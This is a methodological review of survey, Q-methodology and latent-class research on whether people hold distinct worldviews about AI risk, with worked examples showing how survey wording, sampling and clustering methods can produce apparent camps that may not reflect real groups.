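# Distinct Worldviews on the Risks of Advanced AI: What Studies of Publics and Experts Establish

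## What counts as a worldview about AI risk, and what would show that distinct ones exist

A worldview about AI risk is a set of beliefs about how capable AI will become, how dangerous it is and what people should do about it. These beliefs tend to go together, so knowing one helps predict the others. Journalists, campaigners and researchers often sort people by such beliefs, and some of their labels now appear in ordinary news coverage. A "doomer" thinks AI could destroy humanity, an "accelerationist" wants developers to build it faster, and a "sceptic" doubts that it will become powerful enough to justify either the fear or the hurry. Prospect magazine used the conflict between doomers and accelerationists to explain why the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, briefly removed Sam Altman as its head. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) treats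 the same two labels as name-calling and a sign that the online argument has turned tribal.

Writers who go beyond two camps do not agree on the number. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes three: doomers, "realists" and boosters. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, also describe three, though they acknowledge that the boundaries sometimes blur and that many experts hedge across them. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a guide to American politics, lists six. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. These classifications come from reading what prominent people and organisations argue, not from asking many people what they believe and looking for groups in the answers.

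Labels like "doomer" imply that certain beliefs go together. Three yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will soon outperform human experts, whether it could cause extinction, and whether governments should slow it down, allow eight combinations of answers. Anyone who hears one answer and says "doomer" assumes the other two. A theory of camps assumes that most people hold one of two or three combinations and very few hold any of the others.

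Worldviews about AI risk need not line up on a scale from hopeful to fearful. In the three-sided account, doomers and boosters agree that AI is progressing extremely quickly. Doomers and realists agree that it poses serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, should not be a big worry right now. Each pair agrees on something that the third camp disputes. If this account is right, no single measure of worry can place all three camps, because the two ends of a scale would never side together against the middle.

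*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest version of the claim that beliefs about AI come in packages. It contrasts their own view, that AI will change society gradually as electricity did, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. They write that each worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence, predictions and possibly values, which reinforce one another and form a "tight bundle". Someone who mixes the two, they argue, risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". But they also say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other, so the bundle is looser than the phrase suggests. Their argument also concerns which ideas fit together, and doesn't establish whether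 people actually hold those ideas together, since people can hold inconsistent beliefs.

### Attitudes, forecasts, worldviews and typologies

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about AI (the cognitive part of an attitude) from how they feel about it (the affective part) and what they do (the behavioural part). Neither thoughts nor feelings translate directly into behaviour. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a date, and it can turn out right or wrong regardless of what the forecaster hopes. A worldview connects forecasts to attitudes and remedies. A typology divides people into a small number of named types, so it makes a claim about people as well as about beliefs.

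Suppose two people both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. The first thinks no company has the right to take that risk with everyone's life, believes governments could enforce a halt, and wants one now. The second believes that rival states will build the technology regardless of any agreements, and that the safest course is for the most careful developer to build it first, and so wants more computing power and fewer rules. They have very different worldviews despite making the same forecast. Whether a typology puts them in the same type or in opposite types depends on whether it sorts people by forecast or by remedy.

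Real factions split in this way. Among people who worry about extinction, Gage contrasts the "shut it all down" position of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, with that of the AI developer Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving. Child safety campaigners agree that companies should be accountable but disagree about whether the law should require websites to check users' ages.

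### Items, samples and two ways of analysing answers

Researchers study what people believe by putting items, meaning single questions or statements, to a sample of people. Dreksler and colleagues name the sample and the content of the questions as the two central difficulties of survey research, and either can make a type of person seem to exist when it does not. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an extreme example of a sampling problem from outside AI. In a poll that anyone could sign up for, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel recruited at random, 3% did.

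Wording also affects survey results. Pew offers a middle answer when it asks whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI, and 37% choose it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls from 2026. The share who said AI is moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. The choice of questions also limits which groups a survey can identify. A survey that covers only jobs, privacy and misinformation cannot reveal a group that fears loss of control over AI, even if a third of the sample belongs to it.

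Researchers can analyse people's answers in two ways. Variable-centred analysis looks for relations between items across the whole sample. It typically produces a correlation, which is 0 when two answers have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. Person-centred analysis looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. According to *Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence* (Bonazza, Sorgente and colleagues, 2026), the two differ because variable-centred methods assume the sample is one population with one set of averages, while person-centred methods allow for several subgroups, each with its own averages. The main person-centred methods in research on AI opinion are Q methodology, in which people rank statements, and latent class analysis, a statistical model that assigns people to unobserved groups.

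A finding that people who fear extinction also tend to favour a slowdown is variable-centred. It does not establish the person-centred claim that a distinct group of people does both. Field nevertheless infers two "distinct world views" among 111 AI experts from correlations between their answers.

### Correlation without groups

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, concern about AI is scored from 1 to 100, with one person at each score. Each person agrees with a statement when their concern is above its threshold. The threshold is 40 for "AI will soon outperform human experts", 50 for "AI could threaten human survival" and 60 for "Governments should slow AI down".

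| Concern score | People | Capability | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 40 | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| 41–50 | 10 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 51–60 | 10 | agree | agree | disagree |
| 61–100 | 40 | agree | agree | agree |

The answers correlate strongly, at 0.82 between capability and risk, 0.82 between risk and remedy, and 0.67 between capability and remedy. Of the 50 people who see a threat to survival, 40 want a slowdown, while none of the other 50 do. Beliefs about capability, risk and remedy plainly go together here. Eight combinations of answers are possible, but 80 of the 100 people gave one of just two, which a newspaper would report as two camps with a few people in between.

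Yet people are spread evenly along the scale, one point apart, and the person at 61 is much closer to the person at 60, who is outside the camp, than to the person at 100, who is inside it. The camps come from the thresholds of the three statements, which all fall near the middle of the scale, so people at 61 and 100 give the same answers. Nine statements with thresholds at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 would sort the same people into ten groups of ten.

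Clustering software does not prevent this error. In *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022) simulated 200 people from a single population with no groups in it, scored on eight measures that had a modest correlation of 0.30 with one another. They applied a common clustering method and selected the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In all 1,000 runs, the method returned between two and four groups, which generally differed only in whether they were low, middling or high on most of the measures at once.

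The same researchers reviewed 191 published studies that had clustered people. The median study had 322 participants and found three groups, and none concluded that there was only one. Those studies dealt with cognition and the simulated scores were continuous, so the exact rates do not carry over to opinion surveys with a few answer options. But such surveys still risk finding groups that don't exist, because answers to questions about AI risk are also correlated.

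Researchers can also mistake separate groups for a continuous scale. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes 200 simulated sets of answers to ten items, built from four separate classes with no order among them. A model with one continuous factor fitted the data perfectly. Strong correlations are therefore compatible with both a continuous scale and separate groups, and researchers need other evidence to tell which they have.

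### Five tests

The most demanding test is separation, which requires that few people fall between the groups, leaving what Toffalini and colleagues call a "no man's land" in the data. *Categories or dimensions?*, a 2026 review of research on autism, ADHD and language disorders, points out that clustering algorithms impose categories without checking whether they exist, so running one does not meet this test. A study has to test whether groups describe the data better than a continuum does. Psychologists have made that comparison for most adult mental disorders, using methods designed to distinguish differences in kind from differences in degree, and have generally found differences in degree. Opinions about AI may not follow the same pattern, but these findings give no reason to presume that distinct groups exist.

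A study should also justify the number of groups it reports, explaining, for example, why it settled on four types rather than three or five. Researchers weigh several statistical criteria that do not always agree, so the choice can be partly subjective, as Bonazza and colleagues acknowledge. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* relays the more basic concern that the question of how many groups exist may be ill-posed unless the groups are well separated. A study should at least report how well a one-group solution fits and how solutions with different numbers of groups compare.

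Researchers can try to replicate groups by giving the same items to new people, which tests whether the groups were an accident of one sample, or by using new items, which tests whether they were an accident of the questions. The second check is rare but important. In the example of the 100 people, the two camps of 40 would reappear in every new sample with the same even spread, and only new statements would reveal that the camps came from the choice of questions. The commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, in which Gerlach and colleagues found four types in personality scores, raises a related doubt. The study's method describes data as a sum of bell curves, and it can need several curves to describe a lopsided distribution that has no clusters. If the distribution is lopsided in the same way in every dataset, the same "types" will keep appearing.

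A typology should also predict something outside the grouping, such as a vote, a donation or a reaction to an argument. Groups that researchers build from survey questions about AI will necessarily differ in their views of AI, as Flanders and Nungsari (2026) observe in *Conditional Values*. When they built profiles from broader values and left AI out, most of the disagreement about AI was among people with the same profile. Bonazza and colleagues give a successful example from medicine, in which a diabetes programme reduced distress in only one of three groups of patients, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. The groups should also predict better than a simple score of concern, since otherwise the types add nothing to that score.

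To test whether individuals keep the same worldview over time, researchers have to question the same people more than once. A type that includes 30% of the public in two successive years may have lost all its original members and gained as many new ones. According to the Pew figures that Roser reports, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, but these ratios do not show whose views changed. Even when researchers question the same people again, some will seem to switch groups although their views have not changed, because assignment to a group is uncertain.

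A typology that fails the separation test can still have value. Bonazza and colleagues regard profiles as useful summaries of how people differ, provided nobody treats them as fixed labels. But if people differ along a continuum, someone has to choose where to divide one type from the next, and *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* explains that such a cut-off needs a justification from outside the scale.

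### Why the answer matters

Whether the public holds distinct worldviews affects whom an official should invite to a consultation. A few people from each group will cover the range of views if the public divides into four distinct groups, but if opinion is a continuum, a panel of one doomer and one accelerationist leaves out everyone in between. The wording of the invitation also matters because, according to Gage, "safety" means extinction risk to one faction, bias and discrimination to another, and the protection of children to a third.

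For policymakers, it matters whether people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the danger. If views on remedies follow closely from beliefs about risk, opponents must change each other's minds before they can cooperate; otherwise, coalitions can form one measure at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after a campaign that, according to Gage, put the left-wing senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the same side as the right-wing populist Steve Bannon. A single vote is weak evidence about worldviews, because politicians can oppose a moratorium for reasons that have little to do with AI.

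Separate poll percentages don't show how many people hold two views at once. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Hendrix's comparison, the lowest share saying that AI is moving too fast or should slow down was 55%. If both figures described the same people, anywhere from 28% to 55% of them could hold both views. The same limit applies to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll that found Americans optimistic about scientific advances, worried about jobs and keen to slow AI development without stopping it. The same people may hold all three views, or different people may hold each, and only individual respondents' answers can show which.

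## Shared viewpoints: what Q methodology finds when people rank statements

Q methodology asks a few dozen people to rank the same statements against one another, then compares each person's ranking as a whole. The psychologist William Stephenson developed it in 1935 because, according to *Understanding Researchers’ AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context* (2024), he thought statistics about measurable variables missed the subjectivity of human perspectives. He adapted factor analysis, which ordinarily looks for questions that people answer alike, to find groups of people with similar answers. When several people put the statements in much the same order, Q researchers say they share a viewpoint.

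### How researchers run a Q study

Researchers begin by collecting what people say about a subject, which they call the concourse. Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, studied what scholars of AI ethics think about machines that can reason morally. They took 167 statements from 44 scientific articles and 36 from 17 popular ones, then cut the 203 to 45, aiming for broad coverage, clear wording and no duplicates. Other researchers start from interviews. Shin, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centred Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in the Care of Older Adults*, drew 81 of their 123 statements from a focus group of six care workers in South Korea and kept 34.

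Researchers then choose participants for their range of views rather than at random. Martinho and colleagues, who consider 40 to 60 people adequate, emailed 277 scholars who had published on AI ethics, and 50 completed the task. Shin and colleagues say that one person can be enough if the aim is to explore how that person thinks.

Each participant then sorts the statements onto a grid with a fixed number of spaces in each column, few at the ends and more in the middle. In the study of ethics scholars, the columns ran from −5 (strongest disagreement) to +5 (strongest agreement), so participants could place only a few statements at +5. Afterwards, participants explain why they put particular statements at the two ends.

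A computer correlates every person's ranking with everyone else's and extracts factors, typical rankings that together account for as much of the variation between people as possible. A person's loading on a factor measures how closely their ranking resembles it. A loading near 1 means close agreement, and a negative loading means the person tends to reverse the order. Researchers usually then rotate the factors, redrawing them so that each person loads highly on one and weakly on the others. Rotation changes how the explained variation is divided among the factors but not the total.

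Researchers describe a viewpoint by averaging the rankings of the people who load highly on it and converting the averages into a single model ranking. They note which statements rank highest and lowest, compare the model ranking with those for the other viewpoints, and use participants' comments to work out why people would order the statements that way.

### Four people and nine statements

The two imagined people in the previous section, here called Ana and Carla, both put the chance of extinction at 10%. Ana wants a halt, while Carla wants the most careful developer to build advanced AI first. They and two other imagined people, Ben and Dan, each place nine statements in the positions −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2.

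| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Governments should halt work on more powerful AI | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| AI will soon outperform human experts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI will put many people out of work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI will help to cure major diseases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias and misinformation matter more than extinction | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
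| Rival states would ignore any agreement to stop | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Companies exaggerate what AI can do | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The most careful developer should build advanced AI first | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

Because the grid is fixed, everyone's positions average zero and their squares add up to 12. The correlation between two people is therefore 1 − D/24, where D is the sum of the squared differences between their positions. Ana and Ben differ by one place on four statements, so D is 4 and their correlation is 0.83. Ana and Carla differ by four places on who should build AI first, by three on a halt, by two on rival states and by one on three other statements, so D is 32 and their correlation is −0.33. Both women rank the extinction statement near the top, but their disagreement about remedies outweighs that agreement.

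Carla and Dan's rankings correlate at 0.83, as do Ana and Ben's. Every correlation across the two pairs is negative, and Ben's is −0.58 with both Carla and Dan. This looks like two viewpoints, but the same rankings can yield one factor or two, depending on how many the researcher keeps. A common rule is to keep only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning those that account for more variation than one person's ranking contributes. Here the largest factor has an eigenvalue of 2.76 and the next one 0.96. A researcher who follows the rule strictly keeps a single factor, with Ana and Ben at one end and Carla and Dan at the other. A researcher who keeps both factors and rotates them reports a "halt" viewpoint and a "build it carefully" viewpoint.

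### The nearest thing to a Q study of extinction risk

Seven searches of arXiv and the open web found no Q study devoted to extinction, loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. The searches did not cover PubMed or news archives, so such a study may exist. *Disruptive technologies and future societies* (Choi and Moon, 2023) applied Q methodology to forecasts about technology more broadly. Field describes two "viewpoints" among AI experts, but they come from an ordinary survey in which nobody ranked statements.

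One of the five viewpoints that Martinho and colleagues found among scholars includes a +5 ranking for the statement that an AGI could pose an existential threat merely by being indifferent to human values, including human survival. The scholars who hold this viewpoint reject the idea that machines' moral abilities will always be primitive compared with those of people, and one commented that AI will eventually match or exceed humans in every intellectual capability. They also reject the claim that external safeguards such as certification and safety features are enough to keep machines from hurting anyone. They want machines to hold human values and stay uncertain about which moral principles are right.

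This is a full worldview, but it doesn't match the popular picture of a doomer. Its holders think AI in morally sensitive settings is unavoidable and that building moral machines is permissible, so they want to respond to an existential threat by building better machines.

Another viewpoint, which the researchers call "Ethical Verification: Safe and Sufficient", is that machines will not replace human judgement in difficult moral situations any time soon. People who hold it favour checking that systems are transparent, accountable and predictable. One scholar in this group wrote that problems with transparency, privacy and security were far more pressing than anything morally competent machines might bring. The other three viewpoints are that AGI will improve our understanding of morality, that machines cannot be moral agents at all, and that machines will become better moral agents than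 people.

This is thin evidence for a claim about AI risk in general. The scholars sorted the statements in the second half of 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. Only one of the five statements about the future mentions a threat to survival, so the study could not have distinguished Ana from Carla. Still, eight of the 50 rankings define the viewpoint that takes the existential threat seriously, enough to show that several scholars independently arrived at much the same combination of beliefs.

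### Police, carers, engineers and universities

Other Q studies of AI cover particular uses. Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson (2023), in *Safety, privacy, or both*, asked 43 people in the UK, the Netherlands and Germany to rank nine statements about police use of AI, on the same grid as the worked example, and found five perspectives. "Privacy First" gives the top rank to the right to falsify personal information online, even if that makes police systems less accurate. "Safety First" accepts police monitoring of online behaviour. "Protective AI" supports the idea that AI surveillance will discourage aggression in crowds. "Not Me" combines a duty to protect others with a wish to keep one's own data out of it. "Anti-surveillance" is the only one to rank the destruction of facial-recognition cameras above the middle of the grid.

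These perspectives do not fall on a line from trust to distrust. The anti-surveillance and Safety First groups both rank the duty to put other people's safety first at +1. All five perspectives also rank asking friends and family not to post one's pictures highly. A Q study can find such common ground as readily as disagreement, although several participants said their reasons for the second ranking had nothing to do with the police.

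Shin and colleagues had 17 caregivers, nurses and social workers rank 34 statements about an AI "virtual human", a talking assistant that they had used at work for at least 15 days. "Active Acceptors" trusted the device and wanted it to monitor patients. "Improvement Seekers" found it slow and of little practical use. "Emotional Support Seekers" agreed most strongly that they could tell it things they couldn't easily say to other people, but disagreed that it helped them respond to changes in a patient's condition. On an approval scale, this last group would probably have scored somewhere in the middle, and the score would not have shown what its members valued.

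In *Typology of civil engineers’ mental model about artificial intelligence*, Feili, Rajabi Shabankareh and colleagues (2026) asked 11 engineers to rank 31 statements. Engineers with what they call a "concerned-hopeful" mindset want AI to state its uncertainty. Those with a "black-box" mindset are preoccupied with the opacity of algorithms, and those with a "results-oriented" mindset value better project management and fewer errors.

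In the study of AI readiness, 43 graduate students and faculty at one university in Qatar ranked 35 statements by how relevant each was to their own readiness to use AI in research. The largest group, of 16 people, wanted to teach themselves and opposed any ban on AI in research. A group of eight put ethical rules and disclosure first and approved of a ban. The researchers kept five factors but split one in two because some people loaded positively on it and others negatively, meaning that the two sets of people ranked the statements in roughly opposite ways.

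| Study | People | Statements | Viewpoints | People assigned to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinho and colleagues | 50 | 45 | 5 | 8 |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | 43 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| *Understanding Researchers’ AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context* | 43 | 35 | 6 | 10 |
| Shin and colleagues | 17 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Feili and colleagues | 11 | 31 | 3 | 0 |

### How far the statements decide the result

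The choice of statements limits which viewpoints a Q study can find, just as the choice of questions does in a survey. The engineers' 31 statements cover job threats, costs, data security and errors, but none mentions extinction or loss of human control.

When people rank only nine statements, one badly worded statement can strongly affect the results. Applying the formula from the worked example to the model rankings of Privacy First and Safety First gives a correlation of −0.33. The entire correlation comes from one statement, which Safety First ranks at +2 and Privacy First at −2, because the agreements and disagreements on the other eight cancel out. According to that statement, police monitoring online is acceptable if it keeps people safe, but any monitoring offline is not. Someone could reject it because they dislike online monitoring or because they don't think life offline deserves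 special protection. Ezzeddine and colleagues acknowledge that some of their statements contained two propositions, and they relied on interviews to find out which one people were reacting to.

The other nine correlations between the five model rankings run from −0.17 to 0.42, and seven of them are within 0.2 of zero. These low correlations are weak evidence that the viewpoints are distinct, because the usual method of rotation keeps factors at right angles to one another, which pushes the correlations towards zero whatever people believe. The same applies to the correlations between the caregivers' three types, which run from −0.08 to 0.06.

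### How many viewpoints to keep

Researchers have no agreed way to choose the number of factors. Ezzeddine and colleagues tried several tests on the police data. The eigenvalue rule gave five factors, a plot of the eigenvalues suggested three to five, and a test based on standard errors gave three. They kept five because using three would have meant disregarding nine of their 43 participants, and they did not want to lose less common views. That is a sensible reason for an exploratory study, but it does not settle whether the public has three perspectives on the police use of AI or five.

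In Qatar, the researchers preferred five factors to four partly because five explained 51% of the variation and four only 45%. An extra factor always explains more, so the same comparison would have favoured six over five. Martinho and colleagues chose the smallest number of factors that gave each one at least three defining rankings, with only one factor having exactly three. This rule is clear, but it is meant to make interpretation easier and doesn't test whether the fifth viewpoint would appear among other scholars.

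The police study has a more serious statistical weakness. The nine positions in each ranking always add up to zero, so eight factors are enough to reproduce any set of rankings perfectly, including random ones. The five published factors account for 79% of the variation, but the five largest factors would account for roughly four fifths even if 43 people had ranked the nine cards at random.

The threshold for belonging to a perspective was also low. Q researchers commonly treat a loading as significant if it exceeds 2.58 divided by the square root of the number of statements, which is 0.44 for 34 statements and 0.86 for nine. Ezzeddine and colleagues used 0.39, which the formula gives if the number of participants, 43, replaces the number of statements. Two people who arranged nine cards at random would have a correlation of at least 0.39 about one time in six.

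The five perspectives may still be real. One participant thought people could destroy a camera that was harming them, while another thought that police activity in an area always had a good reason and that over-policing was no excuse for breaking anything. These outlooks are plainly different, but most of the evidence for them comes from the interviews, and the factor analysis adds little.

### Whether a viewpoint is a group of people

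Strictly, a factor in Q methodology is a direction along which people differ. Everyone has a loading on every factor, and the method does not require people to bunch together near one factor with empty space between the bunches. Q methodology therefore does not carry out the separation test. Viewpoints are still easy to mistake for groups. Ezzeddine and colleagues write of "clusters of participants", and Shin and colleagues define a factor as a group of people who sorted the statements in similar ways.

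Published loadings show that some participants don't fit a single viewpoint. Ten of the 43 researchers in Qatar either matched no factor well enough or matched more than one, and the authors left them out of the six viewpoints. Feili and colleagues instead counted each engineer under one mindset, even when their views overlapped with others. One engineer loaded at 0.54 on the concerned-hopeful mindset and 0.49 on the black-box mindset, both above the study's threshold of 0.456, but appears only under the first. Another loaded at 0.51, 0.45 and 0.42 on the three mindsets and also counts as concerned-hopeful. The division of the 11 engineers into groups of six, three and two depends on ignoring this overlap.

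The caregivers' types are looser still. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 0.43, but three of the 17 people they assigned to types fall below it. One of the four Improvement Seekers has a figure of −0.64, so she tended to put the statements in the opposite order from the type she was assigned to. The researchers in Qatar handled the same situation better by reporting the two ends of the factor as separate viewpoints.

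Small groups make these problems worse. Feili and colleagues say that four to six people are enough to define a perspective, but two of their three mindsets have fewer than four, and the results-oriented one has only two, both engineers. In the Qatar study, three of the six viewpoints have six people in total. Groups this small can show that somebody holds a view, which is often worth knowing, but they give no reason to think that the researchers drew the group's boundaries in the right place.

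### What forced ranking hides

Suppose Eve agrees with all nine statements in the worked example and Finn disagrees with all nine, but both rank them in the same order. Their grids will be identical and correlate perfectly. A forced ranking records a person's relative preferences among the statements, but not how strongly the person feels about the whole subject.

A statement in the middle of a grid therefore may not be one that people feel neutral about. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe the Privacy First group as "neutral" about destroying cameras because the statement sits at 0 in its model ranking. But everyone had to put three of the nine statements at 0, so a person might object strongly to destroying cameras but object even more to three other statements. Losing information about the strength of people's views could be a serious problem for research on AI risk, since someone who thinks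 extinction is almost certain and someone who thinks it is barely possible may rank it equally high among their concerns.

Q researchers defend the forced grid by arguing that it makes people think. Ezzeddine and colleagues argue that it leads participants to weigh what each statement means to them, and Martinho and colleagues add that people have to engage with views they dislike or have never considered. An ordinary survey lets respondents agree with every statement. The defence is good, within limits, because priorities matter and rating scales often fail to reveal them. Researchers who also want to measure intensity can ask about it separately.

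Feili and colleagues let their engineers put as many statements as they liked at each point of a nine-point scale. This records more information, but the analysis still loses the differences in people's average scores, because a correlation compares only the shape of their answers. An engineer who scores every statement two points higher than a colleague still has a correlation of 1 with that colleague.

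### Repeating the exercise

The engineers' study offers rare evidence on whether people give the same ranking twice. Two of the 11 engineers sorted the statements again after one week and after two. Their new rankings correlated with their original ones at 0.80 and 0.78 for one engineer, and 0.82 and 0.76 for the other. On the nine-card grid, correlations of that size would mean that two or three pairs of neighbouring cards had changed places. People evidently don't lay the cards out at random, but two people over a fortnight cannot show that worldviews last. The test also compared only individual rankings, so it doesn't show whether the three mindsets are stable.

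A viewpoint could also depend on one or two participants. For *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), researchers had people and language models sort the same 140 statements about values. They checked the human viewpoints by removing one participant at a time, rerunning the analysis and comparing the results with the originals. Anyone with the raw rankings can do this, and it would be especially informative for a mindset defined by two engineers. But the check only tests viewpoints within one sample, and these researchers recruited theirs through personal networks.

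To show that a viewpoint recurs, researchers need to study new people, ideally with the same statements so that they can correlate the old model ranking with the new one. In most studies of AI, researchers have instead written new statements for each setting. Chaaban, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student Teachers’ Agency in an AI-Supported Learning Environment*, found three viewpoints in 22 rankings by student teachers on a course with a chatbot. Chaaban, Jung and Jansen (2026), in *What it means to learn with GenAI*, also found three viewpoints when 31 student teachers ranked 44 statements. These were AI as a partner, scepticism about AI, and the use of AI for practical efficiency.

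The caregivers' acceptors and critics may look like the partners and sceptics, and the results-oriented engineers like the students who want a shortcut. These resemblances may be real, but they may also arise because researchers choose statements for, against and about the practicalities of a technology, then name each factor after its highest-ranked statements. Researchers have also used Q methodology to study other emerging technologies. In *Understanding the social construction of the metaverse with Q methodology*, Zhou, Wang and Mayer (2024) had 46 people from 14 countries rank cards online to study views of the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. But one study cannot show whether its viewpoints would appear again in another.

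### How many people hold each view

Q researchers acknowledge that their studies do not measure how common each viewpoint is. Martinho and colleagues write that Q studies typically make no claim that the relative sizes of their groups match the population. Feili and colleagues describe the aim as revealing patterns of thought, not counting how many people hold each. In the police study, 10 of the 43 participants held the Privacy First view. But the German participants were mostly young women, the Dutch had experience in cybersecurity and the British had a migration background, so the figure is not a useful estimate of the share of Europeans who would agree.

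A Q study can show that a viewpoint exists among its participants, but not that it has found every viewpoint. Researchers usually defend small, hand-picked samples by arguing that a study needs only enough variety to reveal each view. Martinho and colleagues argue that it does little harm if people with strong opinions are more likely to take part, provided that enough neutral people also do. They concede that some of the scholars who never finished the task may have held views that the study missed. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because 227 of the 277 invitations produced no completed ranking.

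Researchers also can't learn much from such samples about who holds which view. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that personal experience matters more than nationality or professional background, and write that every perspective included people from all three countries. But their table lists no Dutch participants under Safety First, although 15 of the 16 appear under the other four perspectives. Perhaps people who know about cybersecurity are less willing to trust police monitoring, or perhaps the absence is due to chance, since only seven people in the study held that view.

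Practical advice often goes further than this evidence supports. Feili and colleagues recommend a separate message for each mindset, with explanations of algorithms for black-box engineers and proof of economic returns for results-oriented ones. To follow this advice, a professional body would first need to know how many engineers hold each mindset and how to recognise them. It would have to present a short set of the statements to a large random sample of engineers, measure how strongly they hold their views, and analyse the answers with a method that estimates group sizes, such as latent class analysis.

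## Latent classes: how a survey is divided into hidden groups

Researchers apply latent class analysis (LCA) to the answers of hundreds or thousands of survey respondents. They assume the population consists of a few unobserved classes, and that a person's class affects how likely they are to give each answer. A computer then looks for the classes that would make the actual answers most probable.

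### Class shares and answer probabilities

The model consists of class shares, which are the proportions of the population in each class, and answer probabilities, which are the chances that a member of a given class gives each possible answer to each item. Members of the same class can answer differently. For example, if they have a 0.8 probability of saying yes to a yes-or-no item, about a fifth of them will say no.

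Suppose that 60% of a population are in a worried class, whose members say yes to each of three items about AI with probability 0.8. The other 40% are in an unworried class, whose members say yes with probability 0.2. A worried person answers yes, yes, no with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and an unworried person does so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Multiplying by the class shares gives 0.0768 and 0.0128, which add up to 0.0896. So about 9% of the population answer this way, and the chance that one of them is in the worried class is 0.0768 ÷ 0.0896, or 0.857.

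| Yes answers | Share of population | Chance of belonging to the worried class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.0% | 0.990 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 0.857 |
| 1 | 21.1% | 0.273 |
| 0 | 21.0% | 0.023 |

A researcher who puts everyone in their more probable class will misplace 10.4% of them, even though the model is exactly right.

For any number of classes and items, the probability of a set of answers is

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × P(y₁ | k) × … × P(y_J | k),

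where πₖ is the share of class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Multiplying the answer probabilities together is legitimate only under local independence, the assumption that answers to different items are unrelated among people of the same class. In the example, any two items have a correlation of 0.35 across the whole population, and the difference between the classes accounts for all of it. Among worried people alone, the correlation is zero.

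If the first two items were the same question in slightly different words, the second yes would add no information. The person who answered yes, yes, no would in effect have given one yes and one no, and their chance of belonging to the worried class would be 0.6. The model would still give 0.857 because it counts the same evidence twice. Overlapping items therefore make class assignments look more certain than they are.

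### Estimation by repeated reassignment

In a real survey, researchers know people's answers but not the class shares or the answer probabilities. They usually estimate both with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. Suppose 1,000 people answer in the proportions shown in the table, and the algorithm starts with two classes of equal size, in which the probability of answering yes to each question is 0.7 for the first class and 0.3 for the second. Under that guess, a person who answers yes, yes, no has a 0.7 chance of belonging to the first class, so the algorithm counts them as 0.7 of a member of the first class and 0.3 of a member of the second.

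After dividing everyone this way, the computer recalculates the classes. The first now has 55% of the people, and its members say yes 78% of the time, compared with 28% in the second. The computer uses these figures as its next guess, and further rounds bring them to 60%, 80% and 20%.

Each round either raises the likelihood, which is the probability of everyone's answers under the current guess, or leaves it unchanged. But the procedure can get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers run it from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

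### Choosing the number of classes

Researchers have to tell the computer how many classes to look for. Adding a class never makes the best fit worse, so they need a criterion for when to stop. The most common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which equals −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood, plus the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. Researchers fit models with one class, two classes and so on, and look for the lowest BIC.

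Researchers can instead use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether adding a class improves the fit by more than chance would. In the bootstrap version, they simulate many datasets from the model with fewer classes, fit both the smaller and larger models to each, and check how often the improvement is as large as in the real data. Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007), in *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, ran simulations with known numbers of classes and samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. BIC was the best of the information criteria at identifying the correct number of classes, and the bootstrap test did so very consistently.

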